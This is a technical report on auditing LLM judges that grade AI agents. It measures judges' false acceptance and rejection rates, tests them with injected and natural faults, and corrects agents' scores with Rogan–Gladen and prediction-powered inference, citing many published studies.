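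*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) found a similar pattern with agents that work in patients' health records. The study started with 193 clean runs, 137 of them from real agents, and introduced errors such as the wrong patient or a tenfold dose to make 416 faulty runs. Six open models judged the runs. When they were given only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their paired discrimination was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. When they were given the full trajectory, their paired discrimination was 0.75 over all the faults.

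Most of the gain came from access to the agent's tool calls and the data the record system returned. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement and lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18. Of 40 passing verdicts reviewed, nine had explanations that mentioned a contradiction between a reported value and the record.

### Invariance and sensitivity to change

A grader should also ignore edits that don't affect correctness. Invariance is the share of these edits that leave the verdict unchanged. Sensitivity to change, which differs from the sensitivity in J, is the share of correctness-altering edits that change the verdict.

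A grader can do well on one measure and fail the other. One that passes everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity to change of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both average 0.5, so an audit has to report the two measures separately. The Llama judge, which flagged nearly every run, would look very stable in a test that used only harmless edits.

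Chen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong or too broad. A study of consistency alone would not have shown that the judges usually kept their verdict when it should have changed.

Edits that look harmless need checking too. Chen and colleagues' generator padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim. The team eventually dropped both types of edit that lengthened the text, because human annotators could not agree on whether the meaning had changed. In a solved game, a program can settle this by relabeling the edited run.

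Sensitivity to change doesn't record which way the verdict moved. A grader that fails every clean run and passes every faulty one would score a perfect 1 on it, but −1 on paired discrimination.

### Injected faults and natural ones

Injecting a fault into an agent's run gives the auditor an exact label, the fault's location, and the original run as a matched control. However, agents may not fail in the ways the auditor imagined.

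Mohammadi tested this by using Qwen 14B as the agent in 60 runs. The automatic checks flagged 13 of them, all for stopping early. The step-by-step judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 injected early stops. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read like a resolution, unlike the holding message that the injector always wrote. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checks passed, compared with 4 for the step-by-step judge. J was about 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-by-step judge, which had been far ahead on injected faults. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the judges, and the checks could not detect two of the fault types. Still, the injected test clearly overstated how well the step-by-step judge catches early stops.

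In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested the LLM judge for their benchmark MBABench-2.0. The judge, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, marks each spreadsheet against up to 109 criteria, such as having no typed-in numbers inside formulas. For each criterion, they adapted a correct workbook into a clean example and a copy with one deliberate violation, then ran the judge three times on each. They also had experts mark 12 real attempts by four agents.

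| | Hand-made pairs | Agents' real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| False acceptance rate | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| False rejection rate | 0.31% | 1.82% |
| J | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The judge missed violations about three times as often on real attempts as on the hand-made pairs. Some of that gap may come from mistakes by the experts, whose verdicts served as the answer key for the real attempts. The judge also rejected correct work more often on real attempts, which matters for the benchmark's pass mark. At the 1.82% false rejection rate from real attempts, the judge would report about two false violations in a perfect workbook over 109 criteria. At the 0.31% rate from the hand-made pairs, it would usually report none. Poeltl and colleagues used the higher rate and set a pass rule that tolerates a few violations, so a perfect workbook should pass 94.6% of the time. A rule based on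 the lower rate could have failed many good workbooks.

Even when injected errors copy the kinds that models make, a model that recognizes them may still miss natural errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice injected errors in multiplication and 4 × 4 sudoku. Their multiplication injector could reproduce 99% of the exact errors that one model, Gemma 3, made by itself. After training, Gemma recognized 83% of injected multiplication errors but only 20% of natural ones. In sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of injected errors and 8% of natural ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to context, since models make particular mistakes in particular places and random injection doesn't reproduce that pattern. Their models had trained on injected errors and were continuing a worked solution,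 so an independent judge might show a smaller gap.

An auditor can sometimes get natural faults with matched controls by starting from a real fault and using the corrected version as the control. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a benchmark on tracing faults in data pipelines, collects real incidents from public code repositories and keeps only those where the version before the fix shows the symptom and the version after it doesn't. In a solved game, the auditor could find an agent's run with exactly one mistake, replace that move with a correct one, and have a perfect player play the rest. Nobody appears to have tried this with graders, but it seems the best way to get natural faults with exact labels.

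### Whether the grader found the right fault

A grader can flag a faulty run for the wrong reason, so *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the flaw as well as detect one. Its five sets of long solutions contain errors from several sources. The medical set uses mistakes that models made on their own, experts wrote the flawed science solutions, and language models produced the flawed mathematics. The programming set contains arguments about whether a program is correct. In the fifth set, which covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, experts labelled each sentence.

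The table gives the best model's score on each task. F1 combines the share of correct solutions accepted with the share of accepted solutions that are correct, so the two columns are on different scales.

| Set | Detecting a flaw (F1) | Naming the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% |
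| Arguments with a sound conclusion but faulty reasoning | – | 40% |

On the science set, GPT-4o detected flaws about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming them. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. Human experts scored only 26% on these, which suggests that some of the flaws are open to dispute. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Another language model judged whether each description matched the expert's, so the naming scores include that model's errors.

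In a solved domain, the auditor doesn't need a second grader if the judge is asked for the number of the first wrong step. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge gave the exact step for all 209 faults it caught in the five categories where the fault was a step the agent took. The Llama judge also named the right step in 222 of its 297 catches, although its decisions about which runs to flag were worthless. As with the proofs, the audit should score the verdict and the location separately.

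### Choices to fix before the audit

Four choices can change the result enough that the auditor should write them down before running the grader.

In a test case, the grader should see what it would see in real use. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, claims to check with and without the source text. The judges' J was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the source and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it, so showing them the source made far more difference than paying for the best judge. The auditor should also record whether each fault appears in the grader's input. If it doesn't, paired discrimination should be zero, and any other result points to a leak or to random variation in the verdicts.

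The test set needs enough clean runs to measure how often a judge rejects correct work. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge rejected none of 100 clean runs, but its true false-rejection rate could still be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. If 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the flags from a judge with that rate would be correct. Adding more faulty runs to the test would not make the estimate of the false-rejection rate more precise.

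How hard a fault is to detect depends on its type as well as the task. In Ghafouri's study, paired discrimination was 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. A test with many dosage errors would make the judges look better than they are. The auditor should set the share of each fault type and report results for each type separately. In a game, the solver can also grade difficulty without a judge, for example by counting the winning moves.

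Finally, the runs should come from the agents the grader will score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges on web-browsing tasks. The judges accepted 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third but only 18% to 48% in the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and length may not be the cause. But a calibration set of short scripted runs could badly understate how often such judges reject good work from an agent that takes longer routes. The auditor should include runs from every agent on the leaderboard and cover the lengths each one produces.

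## Measuring error rates and correcting agents' scores

The auditor can run the grader on the calibration set and count its false acceptances and false rejections. The share of an agent's runs that the grader accepts depends on these mistakes as well as on the agent's work.

### What a raw score measures

Suppose the calibration set has 200 correct items and 200 wrong ones. The grader accepts 180 of the correct items and rejects 140 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.70 and its J is 0.60. It then scores Agent A on 500 new tasks and accepts 310 of the runs, or 62%.

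Some of those 310 runs deserved to pass and some didn't. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the expected share of accepted runs is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

which is the same as

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ.

For this grader, p = 0.30 + 0.60θ. An agent that failed every task would score 30%, and a perfect agent would score 90%. The raw score is too high for any agent with a true success rate below 75% and too low for any agent above it. This crossover is the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, or 0.30/0.40. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two error rates in its running example.

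Running more tasks doesn't help, because the raw score converges on the wrong number. When Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with these error rates, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of θ.

Even a judge that agrees closely with the correct verdicts can lead a study to find a difference between groups that doesn't exist. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that compare groups using a judge's uncorrected scores. With ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of this error was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a level that researchers usually call almost perfect. With pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

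### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Agent A's corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 53.3%. Suppose the grader accepts 56% of Agent B's runs on another 500 tasks. B's corrected rate is 43.3%. The raw scores were 6 points apart and the corrected ones are 10 points apart, because the grader's errors multiplied the gap by J, which is 0.60 here.

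The formula can return impossible values, such as a negative success rate for Agent A if its raw score is below 30%. A score slightly below 30% could be chance, but a much lower one would mean the grader is stricter with this agent than it was with the calibration items. Small calibration sets cause the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labeled examples of one class in its MovieLens data, and three of the four corrected rates there fell below zero.

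The correction formula cannot account for missed defects when the judge passes everything. In one batch of real transactions in *Catching One in Five*, the judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With a raw pass rate of 100%, the formula gives a true success rate of at least 100%, whatever the judge's error rates. Finding the defects in such a batch requires independent labels.

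### How many items the error rates need

The 3.6% limit given earlier for a judge that rejected none of 100 clean runs comes from a short calculation. If the true rate were 3.6%, there would still be about a 2.5% chance of seeing no rejections, and a 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. After *n* items without an error, the upper limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

Finding no errors in 15 items, the fewest that Arawjo's software accepts as a calibration set, is consistent with a true error rate of up to 22%. An auditor needs 368 items without an error to lower that limit to 1%.

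The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/*n*), is zero when the grader makes no errors, which would imply that the estimate is certain. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for small sets of pass-or-fail results. After 100 items without an error, its upper limit is 3.7%, close to the exact figure. For the example's grader, the Wilson intervals are 24% to 37% for false acceptances and 7% to 15% for false rejections. For sets of under 100 items, Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, because most versions were too narrow in the simulations.

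### How uncertain the corrected score is

Agent A's corrected score inherits the uncertainty in both error rates and adds the luck of which 500 tasks it faced. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

SE² = [ p(1 − p)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ ] / J²,

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct calibration items. For Agent A, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00047, 0.00023 and 0.00013. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the raw score. The 95% interval for A's true success rate runs from about 44% to 63%.

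J² is in the denominator because the raw score changes by only J points for each one-point change in true success. The correction divides by J to undo this, which also magnifies the chance errors. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.55 has half the J. With the same numbers of tasks and items, the standard error for the same agent would be 10.6 points. The 95% interval would be more than 40 points wide, which is close to useless for ranking agents.

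Adding tasks reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited tasks, Agent A's standard error would stay at 3.1 points, because the calibration set has only 400 items. With 5,000 tasks and 750 calibration items of each kind, the standard error would fall to 2.0 points.

The auditor can also use the formula to choose which items to add. Errors in sensitivity are weighted by θ² and errors in specificity by (1 − θ)². For Agent A, an equal split of correct and wrong items is nearly optimal. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, 97% of the calibration variance would come from sensitivity, so the auditor should add correct items. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten items of each kind to decide the split. In a solved game, the auditor can generate more of whichever kind is needed.

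All this assumes that the items are independent. An auditor learns less from twenty faulty runs made from one clean run than from twenty made from different clean runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a judge's count of similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. To account for dependence between pairs from the same paper, it built its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers. An auditor could likewise resample whole games, or clean runs together with the faulty runs made from them.

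### Sharing one calibration set between agents

The example corrected both agents with the same error rates. When the rates are shared, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is simply

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J.

As long as J is positive, this correction widens the gaps between scores on a leaderboard but can't change their order. It also widens the uncertainty, so it doesn't make a gap more convincing. The 10-point gap between A and B has a standard error of about 5.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 20.

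The agents' ranking can change when the correction uses separate grader error rates for each agent. If B's mistakes are easier to spot, and the grader rejects 85% of B's wrong runs instead of 70%, then J for B is 0.75. B's true success rate is then (0.56 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 54.7%, which puts B ahead of A.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this error. If Δsens and Δspec are the rates on the agent's own work minus the shared rates, and J comes from the shared rates, then

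bias = [θ × Δsens − (1 − θ) × Δspec] / J.

For B, this is −0.453 × 0.15 / 0.60, or −11.3 points. That is the whole distance between 54.7% and 43.3%.

Fiedler tested the practice on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen 2.5 7B and used them to correct the scores of Gemma 3 12B as well, as a developer might when a new model arrives.

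On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

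The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to use. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

Part of that difference may come from the labels. The key recorded only whether the final letter was right, while the judges assessed the reasoning, so rejecting a right answer for thin reasoning counted as a false rejection. Both judges had a sensitivity of 0.746 on Gemma 3's biology answers, compared with 0.975 or more on Qwen's. This match suggests that something in Gemma 3's answers, such as missing steps, caused many of the rejections. The gap between agents may be smaller when the key and the judges' verdicts measure the same thing.

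Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and not sharing error rates if the values clearly differ. This check is necessary but too weak. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance for both judges, and Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points. Correcting the scores with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie.

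J can also stay the same while both error rates change. If the example's grader accepted 10 points more of both an agent's correct work and its wrong work, its J would still be 0.60, but the shared correction would overstate the agent's success rate by 16.7 points. Something similar happened on Fiedler's engineering questions, where Mistral Large's J didn't differ clearly between the models but its specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3's answers, a difference well beyond chance. The shared correction inflated a true lead of 1.2 points to 20.8. An auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

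Detecting a difference in a judge's specificity between two agents takes many items. With 50 wrong runs from each agent, the margin of error on the difference between specificities of 0.70 and 0.85 is about 16 points, so the auditor could easily miss a difference that reverses the ranking. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, calculates that detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 items per group.

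The same arithmetic applies to Crayton's study, which grouped responses by prompt instead of by agent. An automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims in responses to six kinds of prompt. Its pooled F1 score was 0.916, but the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%. With only 48 responses per prompt, that spread could have been due to chance. Correcting one comparison with rates from these small samples gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Direct labels for 300 matched pairs gave a more precise estimate of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The labels came from another language model, so they aren't an exact answer key.

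Error rates can differ between agents because one agent is better than the grader. Suppose the grader marks two-choice questions by comparing each answer with its own, and gets 80 of 100 questions right. An agent that gets those 80 and 10 more right will match the grader on the 80 and on the 10 that both get wrong, for a raw score of 90%. A perfect agent will match it only on the 80, for a raw score of 80%. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this kind of grading completely reverses the ranking of agents that get every question right that the grader does, and some others too.

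An auditor who knows what drives the difference can partly correct for it. In a conference poster, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping runs by a feature such as length, correcting each group with its own error rates, and averaging the results. This would suit the web-browsing judges mentioned earlier, which accepted far fewer successful runs when the runs were long. But each group needs enough calibration items of its own, and grouping by length won't help if the agents differ in some other way.

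### Using labels from each agent's own runs

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. The auditor labels a random sample of one agent's runs, measures how far the grader's pass rate on them is from the truth, and subtracts that error from the pass rate on the rest:

θ = (share accepted among unlabeled runs) + (share correct − share accepted, among labeled runs)

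Suppose the auditor labels 100 of Agent A's 500 runs and finds that 54 are correct. The grader accepted 63 of those 100, because it passed 14 wrong runs and failed 5 correct ones. It also accepted 247 of the other 400 runs, or 61.75%. The estimate of Agent A's true success rate is 61.75 + 54 − 63 = 52.75%, with a standard error of 4.9 points.

That is hardly an improvement on ignoring the grader, since the 100 labels alone give 54% with a standard error of 5.0. A refinement called PPI++ uses the grader only as much as it deserves:

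θ = (share correct among labeled) + λ × (share accepted among unlabeled − share accepted among labeled)

The weight λ is calculated from the data and is larger when the grader's verdicts track the truth closely. Here the best value is about 0.51, which gives an estimate of 53.4% with a standard error of 4.1 points. If J were near zero, λ would be too, and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the labels, while Rogan–Gladen would divide by a number close to zero.

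Rogan–Gladen needed 400 calibration labels to get a standard error of 4.8 points. If the auditor had instead labeled 400 of Agent A's own runs and ignored the grader, the standard error would have been 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to be above about 0.71, even with unlimited graded runs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, was accurate enough for the correction to do better. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task for a judge.

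Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples even the basic form of prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader, provided the labels are a random sample of the work being scored. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

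PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's biology test. With the same number of labels as the shared correction, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its two estimates of the lead were 14.9 and 13.7 points, when the true lead was 4.8. With twice as many labels, the estimates barely changed, and both intervals excluded the true lead. All of these estimates used the same random split of the questions, so an unlucky split may explain the error.

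The random sample is essential, and a calibration set built for an audit usually isn't one. In the example, half of the 400 items are correct by design, and the grader accepted 240, which overstates the success rate by 10 points. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time, the grader would accept 84% of its runs, and subtracting 10 points would give 74%. Rogan–Gladen recovers the true 90% because it uses sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how many of the items are correct.

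Choosing which runs to label after seeing the verdicts causes a similar problem. Most methods of this kind assume that the choice doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An auditor who labels only the runs where the grader seemed unsure needs a method that allows for this dependence.

When labels are very scarce, it may be worth accepting some bias to get more stable estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the agent's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that the labeled data support. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods, and by up to about 30% with items also grouped by the judge's confidence.

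| What the auditor has | Preferable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels for every run | Count the successes | Errors in the key |
| Labels for a random sample of each agent's runs | PPI++ | Each new agent needs new labels |
| Very few labels for each agent | Constrained estimate, as in Shen and colleagues | Some bias in the result |
| A calibration set with a chosen mix of correct and wrong work | Rogan–Gladen | Error rates may differ on the agent's own work |

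### The limit on label savings

Better statistics can't make the labels go much further. Dorner and colleagues proved that for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can make a random sample of labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. The result covers methods that use only the labels and verdicts, without modeling the tasks themselves. In the terms used here,

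ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)].

For Agent A, ρ² is 0.38, so adding the grader's scores to 100 labels gives an estimate at most as precise as 161 labels would give alone, however many runs the grader scores. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2, so this grader falls just short of the 0.4 threshold.

By the main theorem, ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. The labels are then worth at most twice their number. For example, if an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and a grader judges 90 of the runs correctly, then at best the grader catches all 10 failures and wrongly flags 10 successes. In that case half its flags are false, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 labels are worth 180. If some of the grader's errors are missed failures instead,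 the labels are worth less.

Agent A doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the grader judges 81% of A's runs correctly while A succeeds on only 53%. The condition matters most for the newest and strongest agents, and least for tasks where checking is much easier than doing. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could make a set of labels as useful as one up to four times as large.

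Dorner and colleagues also measured how many labels a judge could save on two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, with models from 2024 and earlier. Using a judge cut the number of labels needed by less than half, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

Reusing a calibration set avoids the limit only if the grader's error rates are the same on a new agent's work, so that the agent needs no new labels. This condition did not hold in Fiedler's study.

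In an exactly solved domain, a program can label every run, so the limit does not matter, and the auditor can count successes directly instead of correcting the agents' scores. The auditor can still test the correction there by estimating the grader's error rates on one agent's games, using them to correct another agent's score, and comparing the result with that agent's true success rate. On tasks without an exact key, people have to supply the labels. The solver's labels can replace theirs only if the grader makes the same errors on both kinds of task.

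## How often graders err in published audits

Published false acceptance rates range from under 1% to over 85%, and false rejection rates from 0% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the studies rather than the graders. The studies used different tasks, agents and mixes of faults, and some of their labels are exact while others are open to dispute. An average would not describe any real grader, so the tables below list each result individually and separate program-made labels from human ones.

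### Labels from programs

Most of the first table comes from studies described earlier. The mathematics rows come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Their labels are slightly weaker than exact ones because a program matched the final answers and a language model looked for correct answers the program had missed.

| Study | Task | Source of labels | Grader | False acceptance | False rejection |
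|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues, 2025 | Game of 24 | Exact | GPT-4 (2023) | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Stechly and colleagues, 2025 | Graph coloring | Exact | GPT-4 (2023) | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Stechly and colleagues, 2025 | Blocksworld | Exact | GPT-4 (2023) | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Stechly and colleagues, 2025 | Mystery Blocksworld | Exact | GPT-4 (2023) | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| Mohammadi, 2026 | Support desk, injected faults | Exact by construction | Qwen2.5 14B, every step | 14.3% | 0% |
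| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematics, solutions by Llama-3.1-8B | Answer matching | Qwen2.5-72B | 32% | Under 30% for most pairings |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematics, solutions by Qwen3-32B | Answer matching | Qwen2.5-72B | 83% | Under 30% for most pairings |
| Cui and colleagues, 2026 | Desktop tasks | Scripts | The study's own grader | About 31% | About 6% |

JudgeBench is left out because its judges choose between two responses, which gives one accuracy figure instead of two error rates. Tan and colleagues took hard questions with checkable answers, sampled several responses from one model, and paired a right one with a wrong one. Because both came from the same model, a judge could learn little from their style about which was right. As a judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing.

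That result is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its J on the computer-use runs in the next table was 0.66, compared with 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. A high score on JudgeBench would also need careful interpretation, because Land and Bikel flagged some of its questions as possibly mislabeled.

### Labels from people

Three of the studies in the second table have not appeared earlier in this report. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three judge designs for web tasks. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in proofs that leading models of 2025 wrote for recent olympiad problems.

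| Study | Task | Grader | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | Steps in olympiad proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5% | 11.8% |
| Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | Steps in olympiad proofs | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | Steps in olympiad proofs | GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026 | University-level proofs | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | About 9% |
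| Poeltl and colleagues, 2026 | Criteria for spreadsheets | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Computer use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Computer use | GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Computer use | GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Computer use | Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% |
| Rosset and colleagues, 2026 | Web tasks | WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
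| Rosset and colleagues, 2026 | Web tasks | WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| Rosset and colleagues, 2026 | Web tasks | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

The olympiad rates take a short calculation. Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, *A*, and the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, *F*. Since *F* equals sensitivity × specificity / *A*, the two rates are

*A* ± √(*A*(*A* − *F*)).

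For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *A* is 83.37% and *F* is 83.09%, which gives rates of 88.2% and 78.5%. The higher rate must be the sensitivity, because the study reports that Gemini accepted between 85% and 93% of correct steps, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-5 did best overall, with a J of 0.73. The best specialized process reward model reached only 0.28.

### Hard problems and strong agents

Part of the variation comes from the problems and from the agents that solve them. Zhou and colleagues varied both by having 15 models, 14 of them open, solve 4,444 problems and then judge each other's solutions without a reference answer. The problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge, and a third set of logic and graduate-level science questions. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the average success rate across all the models measured the problem's difficulty. The judges saw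 eight of each model's solutions to a problem, four correct and four wrong where possible.

The judges accepted a larger share of correct solutions as problems got easier, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. Their written reasoning suggests this is because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so it rejects a correct solution when its own answer is wrong. Another language model read the judges' reasoning for the correct solutions they rejected on hard problems and found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of cases.

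The agent's ability mainly affected false acceptances. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make visible errors, while strong ones more often built a coherent argument on an early mistake, such as a missed case.

Errors in the answer key may exaggerate this effect, because a strong model is more likely than a weak one to give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But Pandit and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human labels. Judges most easily caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three proof writers. Mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more error-free proofs, so a model's ability only roughly predicts how hard its mistakes are to catch.

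The effect on a leaderboard is serious. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and catches wrong ones at the two rates above. A strong agent that succeeds 80% of the time would get a raw score of 88.6%. Correcting that score with the error rates from the weak agent's work would raise it to 97.6%, even further from the true 80%.

Choosing a more capable judge helps less when the problems are hard. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability to solve them. On hard ones, accuracy leveled off at around 65%, a J of about 0.3. On the hard logic and science questions, judges did worse than chance, and more capable ones did no better. None of the 15 models is recent, so the accuracy figures have probably changed more than the pattern.

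### Questions that the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines the judge's own ability question by question. Experts wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three analysts judged each of the 1,200 responses. LLM judges then graded the same responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written or corrected by a person.

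The table gives each judge's chance-corrected agreement with the analysts, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference | Human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
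| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Three of these four judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong themselves. Yi did poorly both on those and on the questions it had got right. Giving a judge a human reference closed most or all of the gap, while giving it its own answer helped little. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with the analysts when given good references than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

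Two features of the study probably exaggerate the contrast. The analysts worked from the same human references as the judge, so some of the gain may come from both following the same text. Chance-corrected agreement also tends to fall when nearly all the responses are wrong, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, and this may be the case on questions the judge cannot answer correctly. The gains from a reference are still too large to dismiss.

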